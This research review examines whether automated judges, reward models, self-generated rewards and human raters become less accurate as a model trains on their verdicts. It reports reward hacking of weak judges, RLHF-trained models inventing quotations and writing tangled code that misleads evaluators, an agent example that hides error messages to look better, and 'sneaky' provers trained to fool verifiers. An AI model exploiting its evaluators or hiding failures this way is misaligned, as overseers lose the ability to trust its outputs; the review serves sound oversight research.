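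Xie, Xu and colleagues point out in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) that such labels depend on the policy that writes the continuations. A wrong step gets a good label if the policy later corrects the mistake, and a correct step gets a bad label if the policy goes wrong later. The same step can therefore get a different label when the policy changes, even if the answer key is perfect.

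The next table gives an invented example that uses hard estimation with eight continuations. Training makes the policy better at finishing from a correct step and at recovering from a wrong one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that succeed from a correct step | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that the correct step is labelled correct | 83% | 99.9% |
| Continuations that succeed from a wrong step | 5% | 30% |
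| Chance that the wrong step is labelled correct | 34% | 94% |
| Discrimination index J | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The improved policy produces labels that hardly distinguish the two steps. Soft estimation would do better here because the gap between the expected labels grows from 0.15 to 0.30.

Whether these are errors depends on what the labels are for. They are accurate on average as estimates of how likely the current policy is to succeed from a step, though they go out of date as the policy changes. Xie and colleagues want a label to show whether the step itself is right, which shouldn't depend on which policy continues the solution.

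When hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models were compared with human labels on the same test set, F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 across the models. F1 combines the share of positive labels that were right with the share of correct steps that were labelled positive. Models specialised in mathematics gave better labels than general ones, but larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

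Xie and colleagues then had a language model identify continuations that succeeded only by revising the step being labelled, and counted these as failures. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised the lowest F1 score from 0.52 to 0.69. When a reward model trained on uncorrected labels chose among eight answers, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 71.5%, lower than the 72.7% from taking the policy's single most likely answer. Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of the chosen answers to 74.7%, and letting the reward model revise labels that differed strongly from its own predictions raised it to 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote among the eight answers. These experiments compare different models at one point in time, so they don't show how quickly step labels go out of date during a single training run.

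## Do automated evaluators become less accurate as the model changes?

Some automated evaluators do become less accurate as the model changes, but few studies have measured this directly. Reward models trained in advance, a weak judge model and rewards based on the policy's own answers all became less reliable during training. A strong judge and a set of weak software tests showed no clear decline. Most of these studies measured something other than the false positive and false negative rates, so their results are hard to compare.

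### How to measure a change

At several points in training, a developer can sample outputs from the current policy on the same held-out prompts and obtain a gold label for each output. Comparing the gold labels with the evaluator's verdicts gives the FPR and the FNR at each point, which shows whether either rate has changed.

A judge's overall accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Suppose a judge has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, and the policy is right 60% of the time. The judge then agrees with the gold labels on 82% of outputs. Later in training, the policy is right 90% of the time, and the judge's FPR has doubled to 60% while its FNR is unchanged. J has halved from 0.6 to 0.3, but agreement has risen to 85% because most outputs are now correct and the judge still accepts 90% of those. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong has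 also fallen, from 18% to 7%.

The FPR becomes harder to measure as the policy improves, because only wrong outputs provide information about it. If the policy is right 96% of the time, 1,000 labelled outputs contain about 40 wrong ones. The table shows how precisely a developer can then estimate an FPR near 50%, with 95% confidence.

| Policy's accuracy | Wrong outputs among 1,000 | Margin of error | Labels needed for a margin of 5 points |
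|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | ±5 points | 960 |
| 80% | 200 | ±7 points | 1,900 |
| 96% | 40 | ±15 points | 9,600 |
| 99% | 10 | ±31 points | 38,400 |

With 40 wrong outputs in each of two audits, even a rise in the FPR from 40% to 60% could be due to chance. The FNR is much easier to measure at this stage because it comes from 960 correct outputs. An FNR of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

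In experiments with planted errors, a program can supply the gold labels, so Egashira and colleagues could estimate both rates at every training step from 256 outputs. But once a policy is right 85% of the time, only about 38 of those outputs are wrong.

The margins of error in the table also assume that outputs are independent, but wrong outputs for the same prompt often share a mistake. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones, and judged 47.6% of them definitely wrong. If the programs were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points. Accounting for several programs per task widens the interval to between 36.4% and 60.5%.

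Gold labels can be wrong too. Under Zhang's first set of audit rules, 68.8% of the programs counted as definitely wrong. That share fell to 47.6% as Zhang found more cases where the stricter tests, or the way they ran, were at fault.

### Three reasons for a higher error rate

An evaluator's false positive rate can rise because the policy produces a different mix of outputs. In the first section's example, tidy false arguments became a larger share of the wrong answers. Measuring error rates separately for each kind of output would reveal this.

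Answers can also become harder to compare as a policy improves, because its mistakes may become subtler and its answers closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person prefers the better of two answers with a probability of 0.88 if their scores differ by 2, but only 0.62 if they differ by 0.5. The error rate rises from 12% to 38%, although the person's judgement hasn't changed. It would take a majority vote among about 21 independent labels to get back to 0.88.

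But a mistake about a close pair loses less quality. The average loss per label is the gap times the error rate, which is 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 for the wide gap and 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 for the narrow one. Lower accuracy on preference pairs therefore doesn't always mean that the labels do more harm.

Finally, the policy may have learned to exploit the evaluator. To separate this from the other two causes, a developer could use gold labels to train a second policy to a similar accuracy, then test the evaluator on both. If the FPR rises from 10% to 40% on the policy trained with the evaluator, but only from 10% to 25% on the second policy, about half of the rise would have happened anyway, and exploitation would explain the rest. This test is expensive, so researchers usually have to infer the cause from less direct evidence.

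### Mistakes that are harder to spot

The best evidence of harder distinctions comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models judged one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges had no answer key.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FPR was 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J on that model's solutions would be only 0.17. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

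Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Stronger models were more likely to make a mistake early on, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. GPT-4o was better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at spotting mistakes, but its advantage shrank as the models writing the solutions became stronger.

Judges accepted most correct solutions, especially on easy problems. On hard problems, they often compared a solution with their own attempt, which was sometimes wrong. The judge's attempt contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems, where it rejected a correct solution. A policy that learns to solve harder problems could therefore face more false negatives.

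These results compare different models, not stages of one training run, and none of the models had been trained on rewards from these judges. The results support the idea that better models make mistakes that are harder to notice, but they can't show whether a model learns to exploit its judge. In the example above, the judge and the stronger writer belong to the same family of models, which might have inflated the difference. But the general pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas.

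Zhang found something similar with code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared correct programs with ones that had passed only the weak tests. It rated the correct program higher about 89% of the time when small models had written the programs, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. A second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so there is no sign that DeepSeek was biased towards its own programs.

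### Reward models trained in advance

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui and colleagues (2025) tracked the accuracy of reward models during training. These models score each token of a solution but learn only from labels on final answers. To measure accuracy, they paired correct and wrong solutions from the current policy and checked whether the reward model scored the correct one higher. A reward model trained in advance and then frozen started out accurate but gradually got worse, while reward models that kept learning from the policy's latest solutions became more accurate.

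The frozen reward model probably got worse because it had been trained on too few solutions like the policy's new ones, or because the policy had learned to exploit it. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. If the policy's later mistakes had instead been too subtle to detect, the updated reward models should have got worse too.

More data from other models didn't solve the problem. A reward model that started as a copy of the initial policy and learned only from the policy's solutions worked better than one first trained on 500,000 extra examples from Llama and Qwen models. Both needed new labels during training, which came from checking final answers against an answer key or running tests.

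A developer can sometimes tell that an evaluator's error rates have changed without measuring them. If the error rates are fixed and J is positive, the evaluator's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy rise together, so if acceptance rises while accuracy falls, at least one error rate must have changed. The same reasoning applies to average scores.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a case in which an evaluator became less accurate as the model changed. A reward model learned from 10,000 attempts at a task and then scored an agent's individual steps. As the agent trained, the average score it received from the reward model on validation data kept rising, while its true success rate peaked and then fell. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't expose the problem, because all their scores rose.

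### Judges that mark against a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with such rewards on medical and science questions. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three frontier models supplied the reference verdicts. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so the panel is only an approximate gold standard.

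Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly withheld it on 6.8%. The strong judge's figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. These are shares of all verdicts, so the FPR and FNR are higher. The FPR, for example, is a share of only the criteria that the panel considered unmet.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous training checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

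| Subject | Wrong new credits, weak judge | Wrong new credits, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The pattern in medicine was the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the false positive rate (FPR) does not. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 criteria early in training, 39 of them wrongly. Later, the policy makes fewer real improvements, so the judge newly credits only 60 criteria, again 39 of them wrongly. The share that is wrong has risen from 39% to 65%, although the number of new errors is the same.

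Other results do suggest that the weak judge became less reliable. Its reward kept rising after the panel's reward for the same answers levelled off, so it was overrating them by a growing amount. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

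The kinds of mistake the judges made hardly changed during training. Both gave credit for criteria that an answer met only in part, left implicit or matched only in topic, but the weak judge did so about seven times as often. The policy apparently learned to write more of what the judge already overrated, instead of finding new weaknesses.

Because panel verdicts are expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no gold labels. They sample answers from the policy when it is given the rubric, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It could help a developer decide when to stop training,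 but it doesn't show which error rate has changed.

A judge can also apply a bad rubric accurately. Gupta and Joshi note that even after a model was trained with the strong judge, judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Error rates measured against the rubric would not reveal this problem.

### Rewards from the policy's own answers

If there is no answer key, the policy can generate one by majority voting. It answers a question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. The evaluator therefore changes whenever the policy does.

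He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* At first, the model did as well as one trained with correct answers. Then its accuracy on test problems fell while its reward kept rising. In one run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of rewards that matched the correct verdict fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He, Zuo and colleagues also tuned the settings of five rewards of this general kind, and nearly every version eventually declined. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

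Rewards based on majority voting start out accurate because wrong answers often differ from one another. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly receive no reward. This protection disappears as the policy's answers become more alike.

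Suppose the majority answer is right for half of the problems. On the other half, 30% of the policy's answers match the wrong majority answer and 10% are correct. The reward is wrong for both groups, so its accuracy on these problems is 60%. On the first half, its accuracy is 100% if every correct answer matches the majority, which makes its overall accuracy 80%. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes, training pushes the policy towards always giving that answer. The reward then accepts every answer, so its accuracy falls to 50%, with an FPR of 100%, an FNR of zero and a J of zero.

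In this example, accuracy would stay at 50%. But when He and colleagues used more aggressive settings on seven models, reward accuracy fell below 1% in all seven within 14 to 195 steps. The majority answers must therefore have changed during those runs, perhaps because errors learned on one problem spread to others. Rewards based on the model's confidence failed in other ways. One led to very short answers, and others led to repetition.

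Self-generated rewards don't always collapse. With 128 or fewer training problems, the model remained stable for all 600 training steps, probably because it changed little outside those problems. He and colleagues also had models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The reward's accuracy dipped around step 200, when the policy began to exploit the checks, but recovered and stayed above 0.5. The true success rate rose throughout.

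### Tests whose false positives did not grow

In Zhang's main experiment with weak software tests, false positives made up 14.5% of the accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps, after specifying what would count as growth. The main measure was the share of groups in which every accepted program was a false positive, because training on those groups rewards only wrong programs. None of the runs showed clear growth. The evidence against growth is stronger for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, where the experiment could reliably detect a rise of about 3.4 points over the whole run. For Llama-3.2-1B, it would probably have missed a 4-point rise.

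This is good evidence against runaway exploitation in small models, but it doesn't show that the FPR stayed the same. Suppose false positives remain 15% of accepted programs while the policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. If there are no false negatives, the FPR rises from 11.8% to 17.6%, because the policy now writes fewer wrong programs. More programs passed the strict tests as Zhang's longer runs went on, so the weak tests may have become slightly less reliable on the remaining wrong programs, as one would expect if the obvious mistakes disappear first.

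### What studies report

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their October 2026 survey that learned and self-generated evaluators lose accuracy as the policy changes, although almost all the error rates they survey come from fixed sets of outputs. They consider this only a hypothesis for evaluators that use an answer key or tests. The main support for that hypothesis is the work of Zhou and colleagues, whose judges had no answer key and were not used in training.

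An audit before training can still be useful. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated how many of those that passed the weak tests failed the stricter ones. This predicted well which tasks would produce false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80), but not how much harm those false positives would do.

An evaluator's overall accuracy on a fixed set is only a rough guide to how much it will improve the policy in training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a checker far more accurate than a standard one on a fixed set improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

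Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the FPR and FNR, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Researchers should also report the evaluator's exact version and settings, test whether adversarial inputs can fool any judge model they use, and report the true reward alongside the training reward. For self-generated rewards, they should report both how often the rewards are correct and how often the majority answer is correct.

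Two measurements can miss a temporary change, such as the dip around step 200 in the Countdown experiment. The second measurement may also need many more labels than the first, because a policy that has improved from 60% to 96% accuracy produces only a tenth as many wrong outputs.

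## Do human evaluators become less accurate as a model is trained on their approval?

People can become much worse at judging a model's outputs as it is trained, but it is less clear that training on their approval is usually the cause. The best-known study found large increases in people's error rates, but its models often lacked the information they needed to answer correctly. In a second study, people's accuracy fell even though the training rewarded only correct answers.

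### Error rates before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is the gold label, which comes from several people without a time limit or from a full set of software tests. The human reward is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward comes from an automatic substitute for that person, such as a reward model. If the substitute shares people's weaknesses, a policy that learns to exploit it may also mislead people.

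One of Wen and colleagues' two tasks was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama-2-7B, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In one run, they trained it with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and in another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

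The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems with about 34 tests each. Its training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

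| Task and training reward | People's error rate, before → after | People's FPR, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models hardly became more accurate. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's questions were no harder. This comparison is especially informative on the reading task, because there were only two answers to choose from, so both versions had picked the same wrong one and only their arguments differed.

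About half of the reading answers were correct. The error rate is then roughly the average of the FPR and the FNR, so J is about 1 minus twice the error rate. With the task-specific reward model, J fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, and with the general one from about 0.18 to 0.04. The evaluators were poor at the task from the start, and after training they did no better than guessing. (The negative value may not mean much, since the sampling error on 250 questions is at least six points either way.)

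Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible people. It wasn't due to less effort either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. The FPR rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This comparison is close to the test described in the previous section for separating exploitation from other causes of a rising error rate. On the reading task, however, the model trained on the oracle reward learned to choose answers but not to argue for them. Evaluators often marked its answers "unsure", which counted as a rejection, so its lower FPR partly reflects weak arguments.

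The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that looked relevant, whereas the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical. On the programming task, the trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

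### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The software cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the policy, and according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at any length. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, which left the policy little to learn except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

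They then corrected the setting with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and having the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

On the programming task, the software had cut about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, though they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward model. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how well people judge the corrected model's answers.

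Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate, and that they had neither prompted the models to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded them for it. They said withholding the passage from the reward model was realistic because people with little time can't check a long article either, and because popular training software also cuts long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this. They also point out that the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

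The human measurements are still valid despite this dispute. The evaluators had the passage, and the trained models' arguments for the same wrong answers convinced them more often. But for the reading task, the experiment doesn't support the claim that standard RLHF has this effect. It shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information it needs, a situation most developers would try to avoid.

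However, missing text may not be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the passages again while keeping the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or prompts must also have mattered.

Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers were less convincing. Suppose that people's FPR on the corrected model's answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. People would accept a larger share of the wrong answers, but the wrong answers they accepted would still fall from 24% to 20% of all answers, because only 28% of answers would be wrong after training.

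The programming experiment is better evidence that training a model on an imperfect reward can make human evaluators less accurate, because its design flaws were milder. But it used only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

People often have to judge work that they can't fully observe. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns in such cases. Let G(s) be the true value of a series of events s, and let o be the part that the evaluator sees, such as a log file. The evaluator doesn't know which events led to o, and gives each possible series s′ a probability B(s′ | o). To the evaluator, the events s therefore appear to have the value

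G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

If people choose between outputs according to this apparent value, RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, even with unlimited comparisons. The overestimation error is G_obs(s) − G(s) when this difference is positive, and zero otherwise.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide any error messages. The evaluator sees only the log, so an empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that the installation failed and the agent hid the errors. A successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with visible errors is worth −5, and a failure with hidden errors is worth −6 because the user also loses the error message. Installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees an empty log considers both explanations equally likely. The evaluator therefore values an empty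 log at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Installing with visible errors is the best choice, and the evaluator then judges the agent accurately every time. But RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. The evaluator still judges logs the same way and now overvalues each failure by 3. Lang and colleagues report an average overestimation error of 1.5 for this case.

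A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this but can cause a different problem. With these values, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors once the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability above 5/6. Suppose the evaluator puts that probability at 90% and installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should skip the installation, but the evaluator would then see an empty log and value it at −5.4. Installing with errors left visible is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.9, and the evaluator values it correctly, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

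Lang and colleagues describe two problems. In "deceptive inflation", the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and appears more valuable. In "overjustification", the trained policy gives up true value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if a policy is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal, and the best policy is not optimal under RLHF, the trained policy must show at least one of these problems relative to the best policy. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

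An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would avoid both problems. They would know that the agent always attempts the installation and hides errors, so they would recognise an empty log as a failure worth −6. People who keep labelling new outputs could therefore become more accurate if they noticed the change in the policy's behaviour. But they couldn't notice it from the log in this example, and a reward model trained on their earlier choices would keep repeating the mistake. Lang and colleagues tested these examples only with simulated evaluators, so their results show what training encourages but not how often real people are misled.

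### Correct answers that people can't check

Evaluators can also become less accurate when the model isn't rewarded for their approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. They then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They sampled solutions from the same model at the start of training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps, whereas Wen and colleagues compared only before and after training.

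OpenAI's 2024 announcement *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* reports that as a model became better at mathematics, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors once the model was highly trained. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so if the error rate had risen from 10% to 20%, for example, J would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.6.

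A drop in people's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to exploit them. Here, the reward didn't depend on how the solutions were written, so the style could drift towards text that people find hard to follow. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most. The decline would probably have been smaller if readers had been given more time.

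Kirchner and colleagues also trained models to write solutions that are easy to check, a property they call legibility. Each round of this training has two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

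The next verifier trains on both the new solutions and older ones, so tricks that fooled the previous verifier are less likely to work. In the main experiments, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

People judged the helpful solutions more accurately after each round. Each round started again from the same initial models rather than continuing the previous round's training. By the last round, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as the untrained model's, although the trained model solved more problems. Its improvement was about half of what training for correctness alone had produced. The method also needs an answer key for every training problem, which limits its use on tasks where people's judgement is the only source of labels.

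The evidence on solutions designed to mislead is weaker. In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues with ten people, accuracy on these solutions fell from round to round. They also tested models rewarded only for the verifier's approval, and found no significant difference in people's accuracy between rounds. But the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected both results. The second test also didn't compare the models with their untrained versions.

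Some of the loss of accuracy from making solutions legible may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. Accuracy on school mathematics was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a method like Kirchner and colleagues'. No human evaluators took part, so it is unclear whether people would find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

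### Selecting for persuasion

A model's outputs can also become more persuasive without any further training. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used best-of-n sampling to pick an adviser model's most persuasive arguments. Stronger selection made the judge less accurate when it heard a single adviser, because persuasiveness improved more for wrong answers than for correct ones. When two models argued for opposite answers, a way of helping evaluators that a later section discusses, stronger selection made the judge more accurate. The study is only indirect evidence about people, because its judges were language models and it compared different amounts of selection instead of following a model through training.

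### Paid annotators and users

The people in these experiments had more reason to be accurate than most chatbot users. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, gave them practice tasks, and kept 35 readers and 10 programmers after removing people who were careless or, on the reading task, often simply agreed with the model. They also paid more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones ($3 versus $1.50 on the reading task).

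Users who click "thumbs up" get no such training or payment, and may spend only a few seconds deciding. They often have less information than the model had. In an example from Lang and colleagues, ChatGPT searches the web, and the user can rate its answer without seeing the pages it retrieved. A user may also approve of an answer because it is friendly or reassuring, without meaning that it is correct. If a developer treats that rating as a judgment of correctness, it becomes a labelling error even though the user made no mistake.

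Wen and colleagues used both kinds of feedback in one experiment. Their general reward model learned from the votes of Chatbot Arena's users, and paid annotators judged the trained policy. The annotators' false positive rate rose, which suggests that training a policy to score well on a model of users' preferences can produce arguments that also mislead more careful people. The problems with the experiment weaken this evidence.

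Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems, but they question how often training on annotators' feedback does the same. An annotator can follow written instructions and consult reference material, and a developer can check some of the annotator's verdicts against gold labels. Users' ratings rarely come with any of these safeguards.

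*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but misleading language also became more common. For example, the use of vague "weasel words" on political questions rose by about 9.8%. The study measured satisfaction and the model's language, so it doesn't show how many of the misleading statements evaluators believed.

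## What do weak-to-strong experiments on fixed inputs show about this case?

Weak-to-strong experiments show that a capable model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training data. Most of them fix the inputs and labels before training starts, so they don't test what happens when the weaker model judges the stronger one's own outputs. A few recent studies do test this. In one, the stronger model was still improving when training ended, but in others it learned to exploit the judge or gained less than it did from fixed data.

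### The design

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the design as an analogy for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and have it label new inputs.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the "ceiling".

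The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one test, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a newer vision model. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. Another student reached only 60.7% but had a higher PGR, 57.8%, because its ceiling was 63.7%. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* notes that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

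In the main experiments, which used models from the GPT-4 family, the students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language classification tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

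### What stays fixed

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and trained the student on those labels. The labels were all made before the student's training began, and the student had no influence on which inputs were labelled. The test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs. These conditions are the main assumptions of the classical theorems, and later work has largely kept them. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts from the same three steps.

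However, the errors are harder to deal with than random flips because they depend on the input. A trained supervisor always gives the same prediction for the same input, so its mistakes don't average out. The theorems on varying noise require every input's label to be right more often than wrong, and this condition fails on every input the supervisor misjudges. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting the labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In practice, the student trains briefly on limited data, and some of the supervisor's mistakes seem to be hard to learn.

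### Which errors a student copies

The best argument for fixing the inputs is that it isolates whether a student copies its supervisor's errors. Every student gets the same inputs, so researchers can vary the errors without changing anything else.

Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of label error on a set of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, and it hardly improved on them. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

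They also made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy, without making them less accurate, by adding its verdict to every prompt as a remark that the answer was "correct" or "incorrect". The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A method that encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions had reached about 80% on the original tasks, but reached only 4.6% here.

Copying can also make a student worse as training continues. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Finding the best stopping point requires correct labels, but stopping there would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. The decline looks like overoptimisation, but it happened while the inputs stayed fixed. If the supervisor had been labelling the student's own outputs,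 it would have been hard to tell whether the decline came from copying or from a change in those outputs.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models, which could be very good at predicting human mistakes because they are trained on human text. The students in the experiment had not been specifically taught to imitate small models during pretraining.

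### Reward models without reinforcement learning

The task closest to preference learning was reward modelling. Each example contained a conversation and two replies, and the supervisor predicted which reply people would prefer. The replies came from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, so they were fixed too. The student learned to compare these replies and did not write new ones in response to the supervisor's labels.

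The PGR was poor, usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. It rose by 10 to 20 points when the student first trained on the text of the conversations and replies without the preferences. Also choosing the best point to stop training raised it to 30–40%.

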